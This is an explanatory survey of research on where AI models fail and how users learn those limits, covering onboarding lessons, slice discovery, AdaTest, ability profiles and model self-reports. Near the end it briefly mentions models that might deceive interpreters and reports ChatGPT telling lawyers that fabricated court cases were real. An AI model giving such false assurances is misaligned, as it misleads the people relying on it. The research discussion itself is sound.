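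It is hard to warn users in advance about flips, cases that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates to language models. In one example, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain the flips, and explained them less well on harder tasks. The best warning sign depended on the kind of task. A developer can find flips by running both versions and comparing them, but only on cases where the right answer is already known.

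### Teaching with chosen examples

In the assembly-line game, players had to discover the failure region themselves. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) proposes teaching users about such regions before they start work, a process known as onboarding. The software chooses a few examples for a person to study, on the assumption that the person will apply the lesson of each example to similar cases and otherwise rely on the AI as before.

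The software picks the example, and the size of the region around it, that would most reduce the errors the person and the AI make together. It then picks the next one in the same way. If people learn as the method assumes, and each region has a single best action, this procedure achieves at least 63% of the improvement from the best possible set of examples.

To test the lessons, the researchers recruited 150 people online to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. They had wanted to use a real AI, but found only a few small regions where it failed. So they simulated one that was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others.

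One group studied nine examples. For each, they answered a question, saw the right answer and the AI's answer, compared two similar cases with opposite lessons, and wrote down a rule. In the test, they could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. Their final answers scored 58.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answers. A group without lessons scored 57.6, but had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers.

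Only 25 of the 50 people in the lesson group worked out which topics the AI was good or bad at. They scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the group. Differences in ability or effort may explain some of this gap, since people who read the examples more carefully probably read the test passages more carefully too. Others wrote rules that were too broad, saying for example that the AI was good at questions about people, when the right topic was musicians. This result led the researchers to have software write the rules.

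### How software finds a rule and describes it

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the later system, IntegrAI, which looks for groups of cases in which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should rely on it. For each case, it needs the right answer, the AI's answer, a person's unaided answer, and a record of whether a person relied on the AI.

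For a group of cases N and a rule r, which is either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", the system calculates

G(N, r) = the sum over cases in N of [loss from the person's present choice − loss from following r]

If a wrong final answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, G is the number of errors the rule would prevent. For a user who always follows the fox classifier, the rule "ignore the AI at night" has a gain of about 70, because it replaces 100 errors with about 30. If the user already ignored the AI at night, the gain would be zero, even though night pictures would still be a failure region. The objective is therefore to correct the user's habits rather than map the whole competence envelope.

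The software finds and describes the groups in four steps:

1. It turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar cases lie close together.
2. It searches for a centre and radius that enclose a group with a high gain. The group must be neither too small nor too large, and one rule must suit most of its cases. The software then updates its picture of the user's habits and searches for the next group.
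3. It gives a language model 15 examples from inside the group and five from outside, and asks for a description that tells them apart.
4. It looks for counterexamples. These are cases outside the group that match the description closely and cases inside that match it poorly. The language model sees them and writes a better description.

In one example, the group consists of pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentions highways, night and weather but not the absence of cars. The software then finds a picture of a busy city street at night that resembles the description but is outside the group. After two rounds of corrections, the description specifies an uncongested highway. Without such outside examples, a description can be too general. For pictures that all contained an apple, the language model wrote "fruit" when given only those pictures and "apple" when given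 others for comparison.

Each group then becomes a lesson. The user tries a case from it, learns whether they and the AI were right, and reads the description and the rule. They can also browse the group's cases and see how accurate people and the AI are on the whole group. At the end, they repeat any lessons they got wrong.

### Two tasks with different results

Mozannar and colleagues tested these lessons on two tasks. In one, participants judged whether blurred road pictures contained a traffic light, with help from an image model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI whenever a test case fell into one of the groups.

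| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With practice on groups from another method | 80.4% | – |

Lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without lessons, the only significant improvement. The people in the last row had practice and feedback on groups found by an older program called DOMINO, but no descriptions. They scored 2.2 points below the people with full lessons. With about 50 people in each condition, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the training as a whole helped, but weaker evidence that the descriptions or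 IntegrAI's choice of groups made the difference.

Showing recommendations alongside the lessons added no benefit, and participants took 7.6 seconds per picture with both, compared with 5.9 seconds with lessons alone. On the exam questions, lessons made no difference to accuracy. Recommendations alone lowered accuracy by about five points, though this drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and added six seconds per question.

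Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exam results. GPT-3.5 gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer and sometimes expressed uncertainty, so people already had some warning. It was also about 20 points more accurate than the participants, so there were probably few groups of questions on which they would have done better by ignoring it.

### Why the lessons failed on exam questions

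A language model's errors might be too scattered to teach, software might describe them badly, or the test might miss what people had learned. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined each of these explanations. To decide whether a group of cases was worth teaching, they used two measures:

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

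error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

For the fox classifier's night pictures, coverage is 100/100 = 1 and the error ratio is 100/50 = 2. A group with high coverage contains many of the errors, and a group with a high error ratio gives users good reason to be wary.

The researchers sorted exam questions by subject and school mathematics problems by the skill they required. They then looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one question in three wrong. Among the school problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. Every mathematics subject in the exam collection also met the threshold for GPT-3.5. The errors were therefore concentrated enough to teach to users, at least for these models and questions.

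Software often failed to describe the groups accurately. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate how well the generated descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings agreed closely with a person's. IntegrAI's descriptions averaged at most 3.25 on any set of errors. A description rated 3 often left out something important and could mislead users.

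A simpler method, which showed GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5. Both methods' scores may overstate how well they work, because the measure uses the best match to each known group and does not penalize extra descriptions that are false.

The researchers then repeated the exam study with a different test. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them IntegrAI's original descriptions, and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant. But no group answered twice without lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time. Another limitation is that the participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends.

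The average hides large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

These figures come from very few questions per subject, but the drops are too large to ignore. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't clearly fit. So a user can learn a correct rule and still make worse decisions by using it where it doesn't apply.

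Ignoring the AI is also not always sensible when a user expects it to fail. If GPT-3.5 gets 60% of a group of questions right, the error ratio is 40/60 = 0.67, high enough for the group to count as worth teaching. But a user who gets 53% right alone would still do better by following GPT-3.5. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to guide people who know they should not rely on the AI but cannot do the task without it.

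Choosing fewer lessons might reduce the confusion. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends short descriptions of failures that are common or have serious consequences. It also advises telling users when to distrust the AI and how to correct it.

### Groups of errors and their names

Other researchers look for failure regions to help developers repair a model or decide where to use it. They call a group of cases a slice, and they call the search for slices with many errors slice discovery. Early programs compared error rates across categories recorded in the data, such as the time of day. As *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out, this works only if someone has recorded the right categories. Later programs such as DOMINO group similar errors together, but a person or another model then has to work out what the cases in a group have in common.

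In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can tell from groups of errors where a model does badly. They showed 15 people groups of pictures in which an image model had missed an object. Forty of the groups came from DOMINO or a similar program, PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of errors. For each group, participants described a kind of picture on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on new pictures that matched each description.

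Participants' descriptions were more likely to be correct for the groups from the two programs than for random errors. But descriptions that fitted more of the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct. For example, if a group of missed stop signs is mostly snowy scenes, a user may conclude that snow causes the errors. The group doesn't include the snowy scenes in which the model found the sign, so the model may do just as well in snow as elsewhere. Participants also often described the same group differently.

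Newer methods try to make the names more reliable. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose reasons for failure and then tests them statistically against the pictures. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works with models that first identify concepts in a picture and then use them to choose a label. It traces errors back to those concepts, so it doesn't need a separate language model to guess the explanation. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test questions by which of 18 language models fail them, so questions on different topics can belong to the same group. These methods may find better groups, but users still have to recognise new cases that belong to them, which some of Stringham's participants got wrong.

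A category's name can also misdescribe the error. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) used a language model to sort the reasoning failures of 12 other models in 11 languages. One category, in which a model notices part of a problem and later drops it, appeared to dominate everywhere, but half of all failures fit more than one category. In one round of testing, two translations were also missing an essential clause. The models solved the problem as written, but the sorting model counted the mismatch with the expected answer as faulty reasoning.

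### Patterns that may not recur

If software examines enough properties of the data, some will coincide with errors by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tests a way to filter these out with a program called JANUS, which divides the cases into two parts. In the first part, JANUS compares the error rate of cases that have a property, such as a long question, with the rate of cases that do not. It then shuffles the property at random among the cases to see how large a difference chance can produce. Properties that pass this test must also show a difference in the second part, in the same direction and of at least ten percentage points.

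The researchers first tried JANUS on 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to look up codes in linked tables. They made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model failed on 65% of the harder questions and 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed the pattern. JANUS then checked 48 properties across samples from two public question collections and confirmed none, although another program had found groups with high error rates in the same samples.

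The model may still have had failure regions there. In simulations with samples of similar size, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be at least 36 points to be confirmed in about 80% of simulations. With so few cases, a strict check misses most moderate failure regions, while a loose one shows users patterns that may not exist.

Checking a pattern on held-out cases from the same collection also doesn't show whether the pattern holds for cases the collection leaves out, such as foxes in snow if the survey has labelled none. IntegrAI doesn't change how users rely on the AI for cases outside its groups.

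Rare cases may go unexamined even when they have labels. In one of the public collections, all but nine questions drew on passages that were not next to each other. Repantis and colleagues left that property out because they could not estimate an error rate from nine cases. IntegrAI likewise sets a minimum size for its groups, which keeps the lessons few and reliable. But a rare failure can be the one a user most needs to know about, especially if it is dangerous. Labeling more examples at random adds such cases slowly. If one road picture in 1,000 shows a stop sign half covered by snow, a developer would have to label about 40,000 pictures to get 40 of them.

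## Finding where language models fail: assisted testing and ability profiles

IntegrAI and the slice discovery programs search a collection of labelled cases. The developer of a road-picture classifier can decide what that collection should contain because the classifier has one task, but a language model has no fixed list of tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a business owner who wants a model to reply to clients' emails. No benchmark (a standard set of test questions with known answers) covers those emails, and nobody can build one for every use that people might think of.

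Users therefore try a few questions and guess how the model will do on others. This works fairly well with people, because someone who can do advanced calculus can almost certainly add. It works less well with language models, which sometimes succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as an information problem. A model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies sharply between tasks that look alike. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar.

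### What people infer from a few answers

When people choose which questions to give a model, its performance depends partly on their choice. Vafa and colleagues write this performance as

the sum over questions x of h(x | f) × t(x)

where h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions to model f that are x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is normally taught before multivariable. The second model is at least as good on every question. But if its user sees it solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong. The first model's user gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

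To find out how people draw such conclusions, the researchers ran an online survey with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. Most random pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to pick pairs that were likely to. They collected 18,972 examples.

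People's inferences were regular enough for BERT to predict many of them. A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change what people expected on another question. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour had little effect on expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to lower them. This would be a sensible way to judge a student, but it misled people about Llama-2 70B. The model correctly identified which positions some football players had swapped, then failed on an almost identically worded question. It also worked out an economic quantity but got a basic sum wrong. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second question right.

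Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations fitted the models' answers. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the probability that a person gives to a right answer, each question scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

They divided the total by its maximum, so scores run from 0 to 1. The number α sets the penalty for mistakes. With α = 1, the score suits someone who uses the model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with α = 99, someone who wants to be 99% sure it is right.

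| Model | α = 1 (50% sure) | α = 9 (90% sure) | α = 99 (99% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the first setting and the worst at the last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this ranking is thin, because all eight scores at α = 99 lie within 0.013 of each other and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The low level of the scores is more informative than their order. At α = 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so the score is close to the average chance of failure that people expected on those questions. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given it a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering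 questions it went on to fail, and the other models did little better.

These expectations were BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing one answer. People who have used a model for months may judge it more accurately, but two studies suggest that experience alone does not correct their expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they did not. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, found that users' impressions of a language model changed after they worked with it. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted this change, but their performance on the task did not.

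People may also assume that the same tasks are hard for language models as for humans. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux showed in 2024 that people make this assumption even where it doesn't hold.

### Errors on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, measured how far human judgments of difficulty apply to language models. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4, the most capable. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. The researchers used people's expectations to score each question's difficulty from 0 to 100. A score of 35 means that people expected 35% of humans to get the question wrong.

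On average, the models did worse as difficulty rose, so a user's sense of difficulty is a useful guide. But the researchers found very few safe regions, meaning difficulty levels below which a model makes no errors or people can spot the errors it makes. None of the models in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

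The title's "less reliable" refers largely to what the models did when they couldn't answer. Early models often produced text that was not an answer. Later models were right more often, but they also gave plausible wrong answers in many cases where early models had given non-answers. They also didn't decline to answer more often as the questions got harder.

In a second experiment, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. They did well only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where an answer is simple to check. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit from advice they can verify.

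Models now reason at length before they answer and can run code. Zhou and colleagues left out both abilities, so their error rates are out of date, but the pattern they found may still hold. Later work has tested parts of it, with mixed results.

In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose these examples because the models failed, so the collection shows that such errors persisted but not how common they were. In early 2026, many people tried asking models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The question does not mention where the car is, but a person infers that it is at home and has to be taken to the car wash. Most leading models missed this on their first attempt, according to an evaluation cited in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).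 In that paper's own tests, one model's score rose from 0% to 85% when the prompt made it work through the situation in steps. Performance on this one question is weak evidence of how models handle easy questions in general.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found contrary evidence by testing people and reasoning models on 160 problems that required them to find the best explanation for something. People got 85% right on the problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, and 49% on those that at least three quarters of the models failed. On this kind of problem, a user who expects models to struggle where people do would usually be right.

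A problem's difficulty may matter less for the strongest recent models. *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems whose current results include Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, found that all 11 models scored lower on advanced problems than on easy ones. But the gap was as small as 0.6 percentage points and was clearly significant for only one of the weaker models. Solution length predicted errors better, with each further step raising the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth. Users of these models might therefore judge the risk of error better by how many steps a problem takes than by how advanced it is.

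None of these later studies repeats the whole 2024 design, which compared several kinds of task and tested whether people noticed the errors. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) improves on the 2024 measure of question difficulty by using the error rates of everyone who took South Korea's national university entrance exam in mathematics over ten years, rather than asking a sample of people how hard a question looks.

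### AdaTest: a language model that proposes tests

If a user's guesses about easy and hard questions are unreliable, the alternative is to test the model on the kind of input that matters to them. Most people soon run out of ideas. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, designed AdaTest to have a language model supply the ideas while a person supplies the judgement. A test here is an input together with the behaviour that the user expects. The loop has five steps:

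1. The user writes a few tests on a topic.
2. A language model reads them and proposes more.
3. The target model, the one under examination, responds to each.
4. The user checks the results, keeps the failures, and files them by topic.
5. The language model uses the saved failures as examples for its next proposals.

Suppose a hotel chain has a model that labels guests' reviews as positive or negative, and the user wants to know how well it handles negating words such as "not" and "no". The user starts with two reviews, "The room was not clean" and "I had no problems at reception". The table shows two rounds for this topic.

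| Round | Proposed review | Right label | Target model's label | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The towels were not changed" | Negative | Negative | Leaves it out |
| 1 | "The pool is not heated" | Unclear | Negative | Rejects the test |
| 1 | "I can't fault the breakfast" | Positive | Negative | Saves it under a new topic, "praise that denies a fault" |
| 2 | "Not once did the lift break down" | Positive | Negative | Saves it |
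| 2 | "We had none of the usual trouble with parking" | Positive | Negative | Saves it |
| 2 | "No complaints" | Positive | Positive | Leaves it out |

In the first round, the proposals cover negation in general and turn up one error. In the second, the language model uses that error as an example to generate similar cases. The user can now hypothesize that the target model handles stock phrases such as "no complaints" but makes errors on praise that guests put in their own words. The user can test this in the third round or start a related topic, such as criticism that denies a good quality ("I wouldn't call it quiet").

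The user supplies the right answers, so the search finds errors and not just the decision boundary. The search works less well when the user doesn't know the right answer. A hotel manager who tests a model on tax law could easily mark a wrong answer as correct, as many of Zhou's participants did.

The loop also finds failures without measuring how common they are. Two of the three reviews in the second round failed, but the language model had written them to resemble an earlier failure. To estimate the error rate, the manager would have to collect real reviews that praise the hotel by denying a fault and count how many the model gets wrong. The rate might be much lower, as it was for Linja's open zeros once the extra errors in the sample were removed.

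Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* points out that each saved test is in effect a labelled example, so developers can repair the target model by training it on the tests. The user then resumes testing, because a repair can cause new errors. For example, a model trained on these reviews might learn to label anything with "not" in it as positive. Testing it on "The towels were not changed" would expose that error.

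Ribeiro and Lundberg tested AdaTest with expert and non-expert users on eight tasks, using commercial and research models. They report that it made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than existing approaches, and helped them fix bugs without adding new ones. The gain for non-experts matters because the What-If Tool had mostly reached people with machine learning experience. But the number of bugs users find doesn't measure how well they understand the model. Ten misclassified compliments may all come from one weakness, and a user who has saved all ten may still be unable to predict which review the model will misclassify next.

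AdaTest's users still have to decide where to look for failures. Rastogi and colleagues (2023) extended the tool to help them do this in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. They interviewed research experts who thought aloud about how they would test a model, then turned the experts' strategies into prompt templates, which are requests with blanks to fill in. In the hotel example, a template might ask for reviews that express a chosen feeling, such as "satisfaction", in a chosen style, such as "sarcastic". Users can then redirect the search in plain words, instead of writing several examples and hoping that the language model generates more of the same kind.

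They called the result AdaTest++ and watched AI practitioners from industry use it, again thinking aloud. They concluded that the tool helped people make sense of the failures they found and tell the language model what they wanted. They also identified habits that led to better audits. Such observations help show how people work with a tool, but they can't establish how much the templates added to AdaTest.

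### Ability profiles

AdaTest maps a model's failures one topic at a time. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict success on any written task from a single set of measurements. They rated tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science, and two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves.

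The paper's 2025 preprint gives a simple example. Suppose a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. The comparison shows a user both that the model will probably fail and which ability is too low.

The first step is to rate the tasks on scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, each with a written guide that gives examples for every level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l, so about one in 100 can at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with a consensus among five people, though all five co-wrote the paper.

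The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge. They plotted the share of right answers at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve, which in its usual form is

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the task's demand and k is the steepness of the curve. The model's ability, a, is the demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k is 1, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, its chance of success is 79% at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

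Unlike average accuracy, the ability score doesn't depend on the mix of questions. The same model got 62% of the natural science questions right. If most of the questions had been level 5, its accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its share of right answers at each level would have stayed the same, and so would its ability score of 4.3.

An ability of 4.3 does not put level 4 inside the competence envelope of most users. For a tolerated error rate t, the envelope on this scale is

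d < a − ln((1 − t)/t) / k

With k = 1, a user who accepts one error in five can rely on the model up to about level 2.9, and a user who accepts one in ten can rely on it up to about 2.1. For a user who accepts one error in 100, the limit is below zero, so no question is easy enough. A steeper curve would raise these limits, but the calculation shows that a model can answer some very hard questions correctly and still have no range of difficulty that a cautious user would consider safe.

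### A worked prediction

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, and two mathematics benchmarks. The demands are those of a typical question.

| | Model's ability | GSM8K demand | OlymMATH Hard demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | About 4 to 5 |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | About 4 to 5 |
| Inductive reasoning | 4.2 | 0 | About 4 to 5 |
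| Model's actual accuracy | | 90.5% | 13.3% |

The model's abilities are well above every demand of GSM8K, so it should do well there. With k = 1, the curve for quantitative reasoning gives 92%, close to the actual result. On OlymMATH Hard, the demands are near or above the model's limits, so a user should expect many failures. At level 5, the three curves give between 31% and 38%, but the model scored only 13.3%. One likely reason is that each curve describes questions that mainly test one ability, while these questions test three, and the model can fail a question by falling short on any one of them.

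The profile can also be used to estimate how the model would perform if its abilities were different. Lowering its quantitative reasoning from 4.5 to 3 would hardly change its GSM8K results, but lowering it to 1 would make them much worse.

For the full test, the researchers trained a simple program to predict whether a particular model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's demands and how easy it is to guess. They scored the program by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1.

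| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

A language model trained on the full text of the questions matched the first score but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. It had probably learned wording details that helped only on familiar questions. The demand ratings carry over better, which is what a user with a new task needs. A model's average accuracy, the figure that developers usually publish, scores 0.5 because it assigns every question the same chance of a correct answer.

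Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that predictions on new tasks were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The 2025 preprint gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these models on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. If the 88% is one of these figures, it is an AUROC, not the share of predictions that were correct. GPT-4o got 71% of all the questions right, so a program that always predicted success would have been correct 71% of the time without distinguishing between questions.

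The user of such a program doesn't need to know the answer to the new question, or even run the model on it. The program uses the ratings to predict the model's performance from its results on old questions, whose answers are known. This makes the method useful for questions that a person cannot check, where AdaTest is weakest. But two questions with the same ratings get the same prediction. Llama-2's two football questions would presumably have had nearly identical ratings, yet the model got only one of them right. A profile shows broadly what a model can do but misses small areas of failure, which a search like AdaTest's is better at finding.

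Zhou and colleagues tested predictions made by software, so it is unknown whether people who see a profile rely on a model more appropriately. The eighteen numbers in a profile are a lot to keep in mind, and Stringham's participants misapplied much simpler descriptions. A program could do the comparison and warn the user before a question goes to the model, which is one use Zhou and colleagues suggest.

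### How fast the map goes out of date

What a user learns about a language model's limits may not stay true for long. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting.

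A person who learned in October 2025 that agents fail at such projects had a rule that was right at least 97% of the time. If they still applied it to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, they would be wrong on two projects in five. An updated rule would have to specify the model, because Anthropic's results give only about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new average also doesn't show which projects will succeed. When the success rate was 2.5%, a user could simply refuse to delegate anything. At 41.3%, delegating nothing means losing a great deal of good work, while delegating everything means that most of the results fall short, so knowing where the model fails is far more valuable than before.

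Research on the limits of models' competence has trouble keeping up with new models. The ability profiles appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, but the newest models in the study, small versions of DeepSeek-R1, dated from January 2025. The best models still answered many questions correctly at level 5, the top of the scales, so the researchers had to estimate some abilities by extending the curve beyond the data. Predictions for new benchmarks also lost more accuracy for reasoning models than for older ones, partly because the collection had too few questions hard enough to make the reasoning models fail.

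The methods stay useful longer than their results. The demand ratings of the 16,108 questions do not change when a new model comes out, so a developer can run the new model on the same questions and fit new curves. Where the old questions no longer produce failures, the developer first has to add harder ones. The hotel manager can run the saved reviews through an updated model and see within minutes whether it still misreads "I can't fault the breakfast". If it reads the sentence correctly, the manager can drop that warning. To catch new failures, the manager also has to rerun some of the tests that the old model passed and search again on topics that had never caused trouble.

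## Asking a language model about its own reasoning and limits

A hotel manager who sees a language model label "I can't fault the breakfast" as negative can ask it why, and which other reviews it will get wrong. The model that made the mistake also writes the answers, whereas in TalkToModel a language model only passed on what explanation tools had computed about a separate classifier. The manager's answers are model self-reports, meaning what an AI system says about its own reasoning, knowledge or abilities.

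### A model that teaches people about itself

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want researchers to pursue interpretability in which a model actively helps a person understand it over many turns. The language model tracks what the person knows and uses this to improve the person's mental model of it. They contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's internal parts without the model's help.

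If the manager's question suggests little knowledge of how models learn, the model could skip the technical account, show three more reviews that it tends to misread, and then ask the manager to guess its label for a fourth. This quiz would serve as the examination in Walton's account of explanation.

Kim and colleagues give two main reasons for their proposal. The first is that a model with no information about its user has to guess what to explain, so it succeeds only by luck or by writing at great length. The second is their worry that people will fall behind as models gain knowledge that no human has. Earlier researchers had taught chess grandmasters new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. Kim and colleagues imagine a conversational version of this teaching, in which the model identifies what a player almost understands and designs puzzles around it.

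Agentic interpretability sacrifices completeness, because a conversation covers only what one of the two parties raises and can miss important behaviour. It also depends on a model that cooperates. Kim and colleagues concede that it may be the wrong tool for a model that successfully deceives people, and that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. To make deception harder, they suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers would alter the model's internal parts while questioning it, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery, and check whether its explanations fit the changes. This is an idea for future work and has not yet been tested in an experiment.

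Evaluation is also difficult, because the user's replies shape the explanation. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the result depends on the path a conversation takes, which makes it hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues accept this and recommend measuring the outcome instead, for example with a prediction test.

Kim and colleagues' most important concession about the limits of a model's competence is that models "do not know why they behave as they do". A model may, for example, handle long documents badly and not mention it. Kim and colleagues hope that the user and the model can discover such weaknesses together, with the user posing test cases. But the user would then learn about the weakness from the test cases, and the model's own account of itself would add little.

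### The case that these are not explanations

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own output does not explain that output at all. To produce the account, the software runs the model again, which again picks likely next words. MYCIN could answer WHY because it kept a record of the rules it had tried. A language model has no access to such a record when it writes its account, so in Sarkar's view the account cannot reflect how the output came about. Asking for both in one prompt may improve the output, but it doesn't create such a record.

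Sarkar calls a language model's explanations of its own output "exoplanations", because they are outside the process they appear to describe. They are also outputs, and deserve no more trust than the output they explain. In one well-known case, New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases that it named.

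Sarkar therefore wants systems to respond to a request for an explanation with a disclaimer that they cannot explain their own behaviour. They could then offer arguments for and against the output, which may help users think critically about it. According to Sarkar, users mostly need help deciding whether the output is right. A link to a source or an explanation of what a generated spreadsheet formula does can provide this help without describing the model.

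The argument is strong against treating E as a record, but it doesn't show that E is unconnected to how the model produced the label. The same parameters produce both texts, and the model processes O again when it writes E. If the word "fault" pushes the model towards the label "negative", it may also push the model towards naming "fault" as the reason. The manager would then learn something true about the model from the self-report. Finding out how often this happens would take experiments.

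### Whether stated reasons predict behaviour

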